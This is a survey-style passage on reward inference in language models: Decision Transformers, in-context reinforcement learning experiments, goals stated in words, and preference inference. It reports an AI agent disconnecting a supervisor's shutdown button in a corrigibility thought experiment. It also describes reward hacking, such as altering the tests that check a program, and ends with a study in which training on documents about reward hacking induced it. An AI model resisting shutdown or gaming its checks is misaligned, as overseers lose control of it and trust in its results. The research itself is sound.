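*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (Raymond D, 2024) applies the conditioning formula to an off switch. A corrigible system does not resist correction or shutdown. In the example, a player plays an Atari game, and a supervisor has a button that ends the game and reduces the score to 0. The supervisor presses it in 1% of games. The player can disconnect the button at any time without penalty.

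A reward maximiser would disconnect it immediately, since this removes a small risk for free. A return-conditioned model does what high-scoring players did. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recorded players disconnected the button. The supervisor shut down 9 of the other 900, which leaves 891. If disconnecting affects the score in no other way, the same share of both remaining groups reaches a high score, and the proportion of high scorers who disconnected is

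$$\frac{100}{100 + 891} \approx 10.1\%.$$

Asking for a high score therefore hardly changes how often the model disconnects the button, though it may greatly improve the model's play. Raymond D adds that sampling at a low temperature could reduce the 10% figure further. The 10% is spread over many steps of the game, so at each step the model is probably much less likely to disconnect the button than to leave it alone.

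The result depends heavily on the example's assumptions. If players who disconnect the button are twice as likely to score highly for some other reason, such as greater skill, the proportion rises to 18.3%. If the supervisor shuts down 90% of the connected players instead of 1%, it rises to 52.6%. Raymond D expects the example to fail if the supervisor needs two successive actions to shut the player down. After the first action, only players who disconnect the button can still score highly, so a model asked for a high score would always disconnect it.

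In the comments on *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, one reader asks what happens if the supervisor can press the button at any step and the user requests a score higher than any recorded. A model that generalises well might work out that it needs a very long game to reach that score, and that it must disconnect the button to get one. Raymond D replies that a model may represent the benefit of an action and still not take it if players rarely did, but says this is partly an empirical question.

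According to another comment, repeated training would gradually favour disconnection. In the numerical example, each round of selecting high scorers multiplies the odds of disconnecting by $1/0.99$, so it would take about 219 rounds for half of the players to disconnect. This fits the hope that unwanted behaviour would spread slowly when it brings only a small advantage. The source of the recordings also matters, according to the same comment. If they come from a reinforcement learning program that had already learned to disconnect the button in every game, the model will disconnect it in every game too, whatever score the user requests.

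## Experiments with numerical rewards placed in the context

If the original Decision Transformer misses its target, it can't do better on the next attempt, because its input covers only the current episode and its weights stay the same. A longer input could also hold earlier episodes and their rewards. If a model with fixed weights then improves from one attempt to the next, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

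In most of these experiments, the user enters no target return. The model has to work out from past rewards which actions are likely to earn more, which is closer to reward inference than anything a Decision Transformer does. But improvement alone does not show that the model used the rewards, because seeing its earlier attempts may help even without them.

### Training on recorded learning histories

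Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate reinforcement learning programs while those programs were still learning. They first ran such a program on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, from its clumsy first episodes to its skilled last ones. Then they trained the transformer to predict each recorded action from what came before it. The loss is

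$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $n$ numbers the tasks, $o_t$ is the current observation and $h_{t-1}$ is the history of observations, actions and rewards. This is behaviour cloning with an input that spans several episodes. It includes past rewards but no returns-to-go.

One of the tasks, Dark Room, shows why accurate prediction requires the rewards. The agent starts in the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps per episode. It observes its own position but not the goal's, which differs between tasks, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever it stands on the goal. Suppose that in one recorded history the program wandered for thirty episodes, came across the goal in a corner, and then went there more and more directly. To predict the program's moves in the fortieth episode, the transformer must find where a reward appeared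 earlier in the history. In a new room, predicting in the same way makes the transformer wander until it finds a reward and then return to that place.

The recorded program improved slightly with each episode, so the most accurate prediction of its next action is the action of a slightly better policy than the one in the input. When the transformer acts, its own improved episode enters the input, and its next prediction improves on that episode in turn.

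Laskin and colleagues tested this explanation by training a second transformer, also with rewards, only on expert episodes. It performed poorly on a bandit task, which involves choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Expert episodes contain no failures followed by corrections, so the model had few examples of how to respond to a low reward.

The same bandit task, with 10 arms and 100 pulls, also tested whether the model had only memorised where rewards usually are. In training, the odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time, and in the test the even-numbered arms were. Laskin and colleagues report that their model still learned, and handled the reversal better than RL², a method that trains a network directly to collect reward over several episodes. They also found that the distilled model needed less experience on a new task than the program it had learned from.

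In Dark Room, nothing except the reward indicates where the goal is, so a model that improves there must be using the reward. In a narrow sense, it has inferred an unstated goal. However, it is still trained to imitate, so if the recorded programs had been learning to avoid reward, an accurate model would presumably learn to avoid it too.

### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, used a more direct training target. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action for a task instead of the next action of a program that is learning the task. Each training example combines a set $D$ of past interactions with a task, a state $s$, and the best action $a^*$ in that state. The model minimises the average of

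$$-\sum_{j} \log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D_j),$$

where $D_j$ contains the first $j$ interactions, so it learns to make predictions from a little experience as well as from a lot.

Suppose that one of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and that either is equally likely to be the good one. The model sees that machine A has paid nothing on its only pull. This happens 20% of the time if A is the good machine and 80% of the time if it is the bad one, so A is the best choice with probability 0.2. If B then pays out on its first pull, the probability falls to

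$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 0.06.$$

A model that minimises the loss must learn to output these probabilities. If the program then chooses machines at random according to them, it tries A 20% of the time after the first pull and 6% after the second, so it explores less as the evidence grows. Statisticians call this strategy posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling in bandit tasks, and Lee and colleagues prove that their model is equivalent to it under certain conditions.

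The exploration comes from the random choice. When the researchers wanted the model to make the best use of a fixed dataset, with no further experience, the program took the most probable action. The same network can therefore explore or not, depending on how the program uses its predictions.

In the bandit experiments, each task had five arms with average rewards between 0 and 1, and each pull returned the arm's average plus random noise. Given a fixed set of past pulls, the model chose better arms than a rule that picks the arm with the highest observed average, because a few lucky pulls can make that rule choose a worse arm. The model did about as well as Thompson sampling. When it collected its own data, it explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms.

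The transformer also learned to use structure that it was never given explicitly. In one set of tasks, the arms' rewards followed a common linear formula, so pulling one arm gave information about others. The transformer matched an algorithm designed for such problems, even when its training interactions came from an algorithm that did not use the formula. The training labels still identified the best arm, which makes this result less surprising.

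Those labels require a lot of reward information. For the bandits, the researchers knew every arm's true average and could compute which was best. But the training avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own earlier choices as an expert's. The past pulls in the bandit training data were chosen without knowledge of which arm was best, so only the rewards contain information about the right answer.

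### Asking a language model for a higher return

General language models have had no such training, but their training text includes many kinds of sequence, such as tables, logs and lists of scores. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) tested whether exposure to such text is enough for these models to act like Decision Transformers. They wrote each past episode as a list of numbers with its total reward in front, then asked the model for an episode with a higher reward than any in the prompt.

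In one task, a robot arm had to move a marker to a cup, and the reward rose as the marker got closer. The prompt contained movements that stopped 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way, with rewards between about 70 and 90. The model text-davinci-003 could, to some extent, produce a movement with a reward above 90. Mirchandani and colleagues found that a clear pattern among the examples was crucial. If each movement goes further than the last, a model can continue the series without inferring what the reward measures.

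The models had more trouble with a less orderly task, finding a hidden goal in a 9 × 9 grid. The prompt started with 20 random walks sorted by reward, and the models could not immediately produce a better one. The researchers then let them try repeatedly. After each episode, the program labelled it in hindsight and inserted it into the sorted list. Text-davinci-003 then consistently solved the task within 50 episodes, while weaker models sometimes kept repeating mediocre walks from the prompt. The models also improved at balancing a pole on a cart, starting from 100 random episodes.

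Much of the improvement came from the surrounding program, which kept the best episodes and requested a higher return each time, as in upside-down reinforcement learning. Text-davinci-003 was also not a base model. These models are now far out of date, but Mirchandani and colleagues' experiments are an early example of conditioning on a return that appears only in the prompt.

Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, divided the work between program and model differently. They used Codex, the model trained on public code, to predict what would happen after each possible action. The prompt contained earlier transitions from the task, written as short lines of Python. Codex predicted the reward, whether the episode would end, the next state and the next action, and repeated this until the imagined episode was over. For an imagined episode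 with rewards $r^{(1)}, r^{(2)}, \ldots$, the program computed

$$Q(o,a) = \sum_{k} \gamma^{k-1} r^{(k)},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and chose the action with the highest total.

The simplest task is a row of eight positions numbered 0 to 7. The agent can move left, move right or "try goal", which ends the episode with a reward of 1 at position 4 and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the agent is at position 3 and $\gamma = 0.8$. Trying the goal immediately gives 0, while moving right and then trying gives 0.8. If the agent moves left first, it has to come back, so even if Codex simulates sensible moves afterwards, the reward arrives on the fourth step and is worth only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. The program therefore moves right. Better episodes then enter the prompt, so Codex simulates better behaviour next time, which improves the estimates again.

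In Brooks and colleagues' method, Codex predicted rewards and a line of ordinary code chose actions to maximise them. The method found good policies on all six toy tasks, while three simpler methods each failed on some of them. One of these left out the maximisation and asked Codex to imitate successful episodes. In a small shooting game, this simpler method had only one or two successes by the end of training, while the full method learned to hit one target and then built on that to hit both. Of the language models compared, only the largest version of Codex learned consistently, and the researchers had to add hints to the prompts for the harder tasks.

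### Weak exploration in bandit tasks

If no outside program chooses the actions, the language model has to balance exploration and exploitation itself. For example, an agent might have two slot machines, one that pays out 60% of the time and one that pays out 40%. It pulls each once, then always chooses the machine with the higher observed average. With probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, the better machine pays nothing on its only pull and the worse one pays out. The worse machine's average then stays above the better machine's average of 0, so the agent never tries the better one again. A model that imitates the most successful attempts in its prompt could get stuck in the same way.

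In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave language models a prompt containing the description of a bandit task and the full record of past pulls. They chose bandits because these tasks isolate the choice between gathering information and using it. The models explored poorly. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) write that the language models in this study and three later ones often needed artificial interventions and still could not compete with ordinary bandit algorithms.

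*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes research that uses bandit tests to find out when prompting is enough and when the system needs an explicit bandit algorithm. Newer models may well explore better than those of 2024. A model can also explore poorly and still respond to rewards. The agent in the example above fails because it relies too heavily on the few rewards it has received.

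### Improvement with GPT-4.1

Song and colleagues argue that language models can do much more on tasks closer to their training. In their procedure, the model attempts a task, and a scoring program or another copy of the model assigns numerical rewards. The next prompt contains all earlier attempts and their rewards, with the word "Reward" before each number. The weights never change, and the model receives no written critique.

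The prompt also contains an instruction either to explore, by giving a response completely different from every earlier one, or to exploit, by using the earlier attempts to get a higher reward. The researchers either alternated between the two or used a third instruction that let the model choose.

The main test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and, in a separate role, rated each step from 0 (24 is out of reach) to 3 (24 is certainly reachable). In one example, with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model computed $9 + 10 = 19$ and $19 - 13 = 6$, which left 4 and 6. It rated both steps 3. It then added 4 and 6 instead of multiplying them, and rated that step 0. These ratings are more informative than a single score because they show the model which steps to keep.

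Song and colleagues compared their procedure with three others. Best-of-N makes independent attempts and keeps the best. Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own work, and Reflexion has it write reflections on past attempts and their rewards. The table also includes GPT-4.1 mini's results on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments with a maximum return of 100.

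| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, average best return |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 6% | – |
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Rewards in context, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Rewards in context, model chooses | 84% | 87 |

The figures are for the best attempt so far, so a Game of 24 problem counts as solved if any of the 50 attempts solved it. This favours methods that produce varied attempts. If every problem had the same 6% chance of success on each independent attempt, 50 attempts would solve about 95% of them. Best-of-N solved only 49%, so GPT-4.1 must have kept failing on many problems despite repeated attempts. Showing it the failed attempts and asking for something different could help even without rewards.

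The researchers removed or changed parts of the procedure to test their effect. With only the exploration instruction and no rewards, the best results over time were significantly worse than with the full procedure. Performance also fell when they set all rewards to 0 or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. Using the exploitation instruction every time, with rewards, worked about as well as the full procedure.

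These comparisons suggest that the rewards mattered, but neither test isolates their effect. The exploration-only version also lacks the instruction to aim for higher rewards. Setting every reward to 0 replaces the real rewards with false information, since it scores even the best attempts as worthless. A cleaner test would keep the instructions and attempts fixed while deleting the numbers or shuffling them between attempts.

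Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts averaged 0.44, while Self-Refine reached 0.45 and Reflexion reached 0.46. With rewards in the context, the score kept rising over 200 attempts, reaching 0.59.

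The model could not have remembered these abstracts, and the reward was its only source of information about their wording. Length could also explain the rise in recall. A longer abstract covers more of the real one's words, so recall would rise if the model wrote more each time, even without the rewards. Song and colleagues mention no limit on length and report no version of this test with false or missing rewards.

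Results on other tasks were more mixed. On AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B solved 22.5% of problems without the procedure and 46.7% with it, compared with 43.3% for Self-Refine. In the model's reasoning mode, Self-Refine scored higher, with 83.3% against 80.0%. The rewards in these tests came from a scoring model that had the correct answers, an advantage Self-Refine lacked.

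### Flipping, randomising and deleting the rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, carried out the cleaner test. They put earlier attempts and their rewards in the prompt but changed the rewards in several ways. In one version, they flipped each reward within its range,

$$r' = r_{\max} - r + r_{\min},$$

so that a program that passed 90% of its tests appeared with a score of 10%. In others, they replaced the rewards with random values or deleted them.

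The tasks were ScienceWorld and two sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For the Python problems, the reward is the share of tests passed. In the first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each Python problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. Each prompt for a Python problem contained at most 10 earlier attempts, drawn at random.

Showing the model its earlier attempts with true rewards clearly improved performance over independent attempts, but the improvement was almost the same when the rewards were random or left out. On the programming problems, flipped rewards led to slightly worse performance than true ones, but still much better performance than showing no earlier attempts. A learner that relied on the rewards should have become worse when its failures were labelled as successes.

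The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from true rewards. On HumanEval+, the 95% confidence interval for their advantage over missing rewards ran from −5.6 to 13.0 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues say that they could not distinguish the two conditions, which does not show that the conditions are equal.

In this experiment, changing the rewards could also change the model's attempts, and therefore what later prompts contained. The researchers next used the same five attempts in every condition and tested six models on 30 problems from each of the two programming sets, giving 360 problem-model pairs.

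| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement over independent attempts | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improvement, but true rewards no better than random or flipped ones | 133 | 36.9% |
| Improvement, and true rewards better than both | 14 | 3.9% |

Kwon and colleagues call the 14 pairs in the last row reward-sensitive. No model had more than two of them in either set of problems.

True rewards came first in only 14 of the 147 pairs where the model improved, but this small number does not directly measure how often the models ignored the rewards. If the type of reward had made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards should have come first by luck in at least a third of these pairs, or about 49. Ties probably explain the shortfall, since a model may solve a problem every time whatever the rewards, and a tie counts against reward sensitivity. The pairs with no improvement also leave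 little for the rewards to explain.

### Copying earlier attempts

To find out what the earlier attempts do, Kwon and colleagues measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated them. They gave it ten attempts at a problem and tracked the one with the lowest reward and the one with the highest. For an attempt $\tau$ in a memory $\mathcal{M}$, they computed

$$\Delta = \log \pi(\tau \mid q, m, \mathcal{M}) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q, m, \mathcal{M} \setminus \{\tau\}),$$

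averaged per token, where $q$ is the problem and $m$ the instruction. The number shows how much more probable an attempt becomes because it is in the prompt. They also generated 500 programs in each condition and counted the copies, ignoring superficial differences.

| Prompt | $\Delta$, worst attempt | $\Delta$, best attempt | Copies of worst | Copies of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
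| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, but reward of the tracked attempt flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

The model responds to the numerical rewards, and every change is in the direction expected from reinforcement learning. True rewards make the model copy the worst attempt less and the best one more, and flipping the reward reverses this. But even when the worst attempt was shown with its low reward, the model copied it more than three times as often as it produced the same program by itself.

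Kwon and colleagues put the effect of the reward at about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. They divided 0.058, the largest change in $\Delta$ when they added a true or flipped reward, by 0.416, the effect of showing the worst attempt without a reward. Comparing the true reward with the flipped one gives a higher figure, since $\Delta$ for the worst attempt differs by 0.114 between them, or about 27% of 0.416.

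For the best attempt, the copying rates suggest the opposite order. Showing it without rewards raised its copying rate from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding the true rewards raised it to 3.0%. Such small differences are not very reliable, however. For the best attempt with a flipped reward, the main text gives a rate of 1.6%, but the appendix gives 2.4%. The 14% figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate for one model and one measure.

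Moving the best attempt to the end of the list had a clearer effect, raising the rate at which the model copied it from 3.0% to 13.2% with no change to its reward. Telling the model not to repeat earlier failures hardly reduced copying. About 30% of its programs matched one of the ten attempts with or without that instruction, compared with 16.3% when the prompt contained only the problem.

The attempts did not have to be correct to help. In the MBPP+ experiments, the average score was 0.245 when the prompt contained attempts from an earlier run. It was 0.243 when the researchers shuffled the middle lines of those programs, and 0.251 when they mixed lines from different programs, even though most of the resulting programs did not run. Attempts at a different problem reduced the score to 0.122. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model benefits mainly from seeing the general form of a relevant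 answer. They compare this with earlier research that found models still learn from ordinary examples in prompts when the labels are random.

The rewards became more useful when a program used them to choose which attempts to put in the prompt. Filling the prompt with the highest-scoring attempts worked better than filling it with the lowest-scoring ones. This is the in-context equivalent of behaviour cloning on only the best episodes, and it doesn't require the model to understand the rewards.

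### Why the two studies differ

The two studies disagree partly because they compared different things. In Song and colleagues' main results, a model does better with earlier attempts, rewards and instructions together than with other procedures. Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that the attempts alone can produce much of a gain like this. The studies conflict more directly on the tests without rewards, where Song and colleagues saw a clear drop in performance and Kwon and colleagues saw almost none.

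Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. In the Game of 24, the rewards show which step went wrong. A failed Python program gets only one number, and a capable model may be able to tell without it that the program has a bug, in which case deleting the number removes little information. For the abstracts, only the reward shows how closely an attempt matches a paper the model has never seen.

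Both studies used ScienceWorld, but under very different conditions. Song and colleagues attached a reward to each action in the record, and GPT-4.1 mini reached an average best return of 88. Kwon and colleagues described the scores in their prompt as cumulative returns and required a single action with no explanation. In their tests with a fixed memory, Qwen-3.5-9B averaged between about −32 and −42 when the prompt contained genuine attempts at the task. Serious mistakes in these tests bring a penalty such as −100, so roughly a third or more of the episodes must have ended in one. A model that makes serious mistakes this often may gain little from finer differences in reward.

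The two studies also gave different instructions. Song and colleagues explicitly asked for a new approach or a higher reward. Kwon and colleagues' standard programming prompt only introduced the earlier attempts and their test results and asked for code. Their ScienceWorld prompt told the model to avoid low-return behaviour and imitate high-return behaviour, but the rewards still made no clear difference. In their abstract, Kwon and colleagues extend this finding to instructions to explore, exploit or reason about rewards, although they say in their limitations section that the results come from standard prompts.

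An appendix result suggests that reasoning may matter. When Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a short thought before its program, it copied the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. It may have used the rewards, or used the extra text to judge the programs for itself. Repeating the test with flipped rewards would separate the two explanations. The form of the reward could also matter. In ScienceWorld, when the researchers replaced numbers with labels such as "failure" and "partial success", flipped labels did lead to worse results than true ones.

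Model size is another possible explanation, but neither study tests it properly. Kwon and colleagues used three open models with 4 to 9 billion weights and three mid-range commercial ones, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. They state that models with more than 100 billion weights remain untested. Song and colleagues' main model, GPT-4.1, may be much larger, but they also report gains with smaller ones such as Qwen3-32B. They did not run their no-reward tests across a range of sizes, so these gains don't show whether larger models make more use of rewards. Neither study used base models.

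Kwon and colleagues list other limits. They studied only prompts that contain the raw attempts, not systems that first turn experience into written lessons. They also left out models trained for in-context reinforcement learning, such as those of Laskin and colleagues, and they do not rule out that other prompts would make a model respond more strongly. Their tasks also mostly reward what a capable model already tries to do. Someone asked to write a Python function will normally try to write a correct one, so including a high score adds little to the request.

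A better test would use a reward that conflicts with the model's usual behaviour, such as one that favours an unusual word the prompt never mentions. The earlier attempts would then reflect what the model normally writes, so it could learn what to change only from the rewards. To find out whether the rewards cause the improvement, researchers could run the same attempts with true, shuffled and missing rewards, under both groups' instructions and with models of several sizes.

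## Experiments with goals described in words

Most people who use a language model describe their goal in words, such as "make this program faster" or "find me a cheap flight", and never give it a target number. Like a command in upside-down reinforcement learning, such an instruction is an input that selects behaviour, but the two enter the training data in very different ways.

### Instructions and commands

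Hindsight labelling pairs every command in the training data with behaviour that fulfilled it. For example, the command "3 points in 3 steps" appears only with episodes that collected 3 points in 3 steps. In ordinary text, nobody checks whether the writer reached a stated goal, such as when a web page begins with "My goal is to sort a million numbers in under a second."

The page might continue with a working program and a measured time of 0.1 seconds, or with "Here is what I have so far. It has been running for twenty minutes. What am I doing wrong?" If 30 of 100 such pages continue with a fast program and 70 with a slow one, an accurate text predictor will write a slow program 70% of the time, even if it could write a fast one every time.

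Some text works like a hindsight label. People mostly write the title "How I sorted a million numbers in under a second" after they have succeeded, so a base model should be much more likely to produce a fast program after this title than after a statement of intent. A report of success should therefore be the better prompt for a base model.

Instruction tuning makes requests more like commands, because its examples pair each request with an answer that carries it out. However, whoever writes an example usually aims for a good answer without measuring how good it is. The example answer to "write the fastest program you can" may be a decent program, and imitating it doesn't teach the model to look for a faster one. Later training stages may also reward answers that satisfy the request, so a chat model's response to a stated goal can come from imitation, rewards or both.

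Experiments with goals described in words test three abilities: judging which outcomes a goal favours, working out an unstated preference, and acting on a description.

### Turning a description into a reward

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 to judge the behaviour of a small reinforcement learning agent. The user describes the desired behaviour or gives a few examples of it. The agent then plays an episode, and GPT-3 judges from a written account whether the outcome meets the user's goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

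In the Ultimatum Game, another player proposes how to split some money, and the agent accepts or rejects the offer for the user. One user might reject anything below 30%, another anything below 60%. GPT-3 received examples of good and bad decisions but not the user's rule. In the matrix games, two players each choose an action, and there are four possible outcomes. Here GPT-3 received only a goal, such as equal rewards for both players. In the last task, the agent had to negotiate over books, hats and balls in a given style, such as "stubborn".

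The table shows accuracy in per cent. The baseline is a small network trained on the same examples or, in the matrix games, GPT-3 without the goal.

| Task | Baseline's judgements | GPT-3's judgements | Agent trained on GPT-3's rewards | Agent trained on true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67 | 91 | 90 | 100 |
| Matrix games | 19 | 61 | 88 | 100 |
| Negotiation | 50 | 90 | 80 | 84 |

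In the matrix games, the agent did better than its judge, GPT-3, because it had to find only one suitable outcome, while GPT-3 had to judge all four. GPT-3's accuracy fell for most goals when the researchers scrambled the link between actions and payoffs. They suspect GPT-3's training data included the standard versions of these famous games.

GPT-3 also relied heavily on the user's explanation of why a decision was good or bad. When the Ultimatum Game prompt contained a single example, removing this explanation reduced accuracy by about 32 percentage points.

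In a small study of the negotiation task, ten people each chose a style and labelled three examples. They rated the resulting agent 3.72 out of 5 for matching their style, and rated an agent trained with the labels flipped 1.56. Flipping the labels had a much larger effect than flipping the rewards did in the 2026 experiments with Python programs, probably because the labels were the main evidence of what the user wanted.

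GPT-3 supplied the reward in these experiments, and a separate agent learned to maximise it. Later systems also separated these roles but used the language model to produce more detailed rewards. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu and colleagues, 2023), a language model translated instructions into rewards, and a separate control program planned the robot's movements to maximise them. *ROOT* (2026) cites several more recent systems, including one for the game Minecraft.

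### When adding the instruction is not enough

A robot can also learn a reward from demonstrations, but many rewards fit the same demonstration. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. If the demonstrator takes a detour around the laptop, the robot might conclude that it should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person or move in curves.

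An obvious remedy is to give the reward model the instruction "Stay away from the laptop" as an extra input. With $s$ for the state, $\ell$ for the instruction and $\tau$ for the robot's path, the model then learns a reward $r_\theta(s \mid \ell)$ that makes the demonstrations probable under

$$p(\tau \mid \ell) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{s \in \tau} r_\theta(s \mid \ell)\Big).$$

This is inverse reinforcement learning with an instruction added. It worked poorly with few demonstrations because the model could rely on coincidences. If the person sat on the left in every demonstration of this instruction, a reward for keeping to the right would explain the data just as well. The training objective doesn't force the model to use the fact that the instruction mentions only the laptop.

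Hwang and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene were relevant to each instruction. During training, their program changes one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any effect on the reward. For one state, the penalty is

$$\sum_{j \in I} |\Delta_j|,$$

where $I$ is the set of irrelevant numbers and $\Delta_j$ is the change in the reward when the program adds random noise to number $j$. If moving the person changes the reward from 2.0 to 2.3, the penalty is 0.3.

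In simulation, a model with only the instruction as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to be equally good at identifying the better of two paths. Hwang and colleagues also tried setting the irrelevant numbers to zero. This worked well with perfect relevance labels but poorly with GPT-4o's, probably because a wrong label then hid information the reward model needed.

They also tested unclear instructions, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". GPT-5 received the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and suggested what the user might have meant. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Random guesses among three objects, or between staying close and staying away, would be right about 42% of the time on average. With the clearer instructions, 71% of the numbers GPT-4o marked as relevant really were relevant,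 up from 53%. It found 88% of the relevant numbers, down slightly from 91%.

GPT-5 had to combine words with behaviour to work out what the user wanted, so this part of the experiment did require it to infer an unstated preference. However, the prompt included an instruction to look for differences between the demonstration and the shortest path, which made this much easier.

### Inferring preferences from words and choices

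Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied how the wording of a request can reveal a preference. Suppose the best flight for a customer is both the only JetBlue flight and the most expensive one. The choice alone does not show which feature the customer likes. But if the customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", the airline probably matters more than the high price.

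Their program models how a customer with preferences $\theta$ chooses what to say. It gives an utterance $u$ the probability

$$P_\theta(u) = \alpha A_\theta(u) + (1-\alpha) D_\theta(u).$$

Here $A_\theta$ describes a customer who only wants to get the right flight now, $D_\theta$ describes one who wants to explain their preferences, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. To infer the customer's preferences $\theta$, the program gives more weight to those that make the utterance more probable.

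For example, the customer may be equally likely to like JetBlue or high prices, and may say either "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight". Both phrases identify the same flight, so $A_\theta(u)$ is 0.5 either way. A customer explaining their preferences would say "JetBlue" with probability 0.9 if they like JetBlue and 0.1 if they like high prices. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the phrase "the JetBlue flight" has probability 0.7 if the customer likes JetBlue and 0.3 if they like high prices, so after hearing it the program assigns probability 0.7 to the customer liking JetBlue.

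To collect data, the researchers gave each customer artificial preferences over eight flight features and had them guide a partner who booked flights for them. The 813 games contained 2,568 utterances. The program then had to pick the flight the customer would prefer from new sets of three, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Evidence used by the program | Best flight chosen |
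|---|---|
| Which flight the words refer to | 52.8% |
| What the words say about preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Three of the eight preferences known exactly | 60.2% |

Most of the improvement came from descriptions of preferences, which were especially useful after only one or two utterances. Later utterances tended to repeat the same strong preferences, while each new choice still gave information about the other features.

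These results show that requests contain usable information about rewards, but a language model did not make the inference by itself. Lin and colleagues wrote the rule for combining the evidence and used data from the game to train text encoders based on the language model BERT. They tested on the 91 highest-scoring games, so the test customers had communicated unusually well. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) used the same data and had a language model convert the customers' descriptions into lists of features, but a separate procedure again inferred the reward.

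In a more recent version of the flight task, the language model itself has to infer how a simulated customer weighs departure time, duration, stops and price. The customer says nothing, but in each of five rounds the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer prefers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, used this version to examine models that Qiu and colleagues had trained for an earlier study.

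For comparison, the researchers used an ideal assistant, a program that updates the probability of each set of preferences after every choice. The ideal predictor of chess moves updates its estimate of a player's skill in much the same way. The assistant then recommends the flight with the highest expected value for the customer.

Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2 9B agreed with this assistant about as often as random guessing would. It agreed 69% of the time after fine-tuning on customers' true choices and 84% after fine-tuning on the assistant's recommendations. The comparison favours the second model, because the test measures agreement with the assistant it was trained to imitate. But true choices may also be harder to learn from. In the first round nobody can know what a new customer likes, so the right answer is partly luck, whereas the assistant's answer depends only on the available evidence.

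The assistant-trained model's mistakes also followed the assistant's ranking more closely than those of the model trained on true choices. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Tsvilodub and colleagues also transferred the internal activity that represented the customer's preferences from the assistant-trained model to the other model. This improved the other model's recommendations, but not to the level of the assistant-trained model.

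This is good evidence that a language model can infer an unstated preference and use it, at least after training on exactly that kind of inference. The untrained model's failure is weaker evidence about language models in general, since larger or newer ones might do better. The inferred preference is also the customer's, and the model uses it to predict or recommend a flight but gains nothing when the customer gets a good one.

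### Acting on a described reward

Researchers can also describe a reward in the training text instead of the prompt and test whether the description changes a model's behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that goes against the purpose of the task, for instance by changing the tests that check a program.

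The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of fictional documents. In one set, Claude always tries to maximise reward and exploits every weakness in its training. In the other, Claude never does this, and following the user's intentions is the best way to earn reward. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no demonstrations of it. They trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then put some of them through further training stages that rewarded very different things.

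| Training stage | What it rewarded |
|---|---|
| Fictional documents | nothing (text prediction) |
| Formatting stage | answers in the right format |
| Supervised fine-tuning | nothing (imitation of example answers) |
| Standard reinforcement learning | helpful, honest and harmless answers |
| Additional toy experiment | proper solutions and reward hacks alike |

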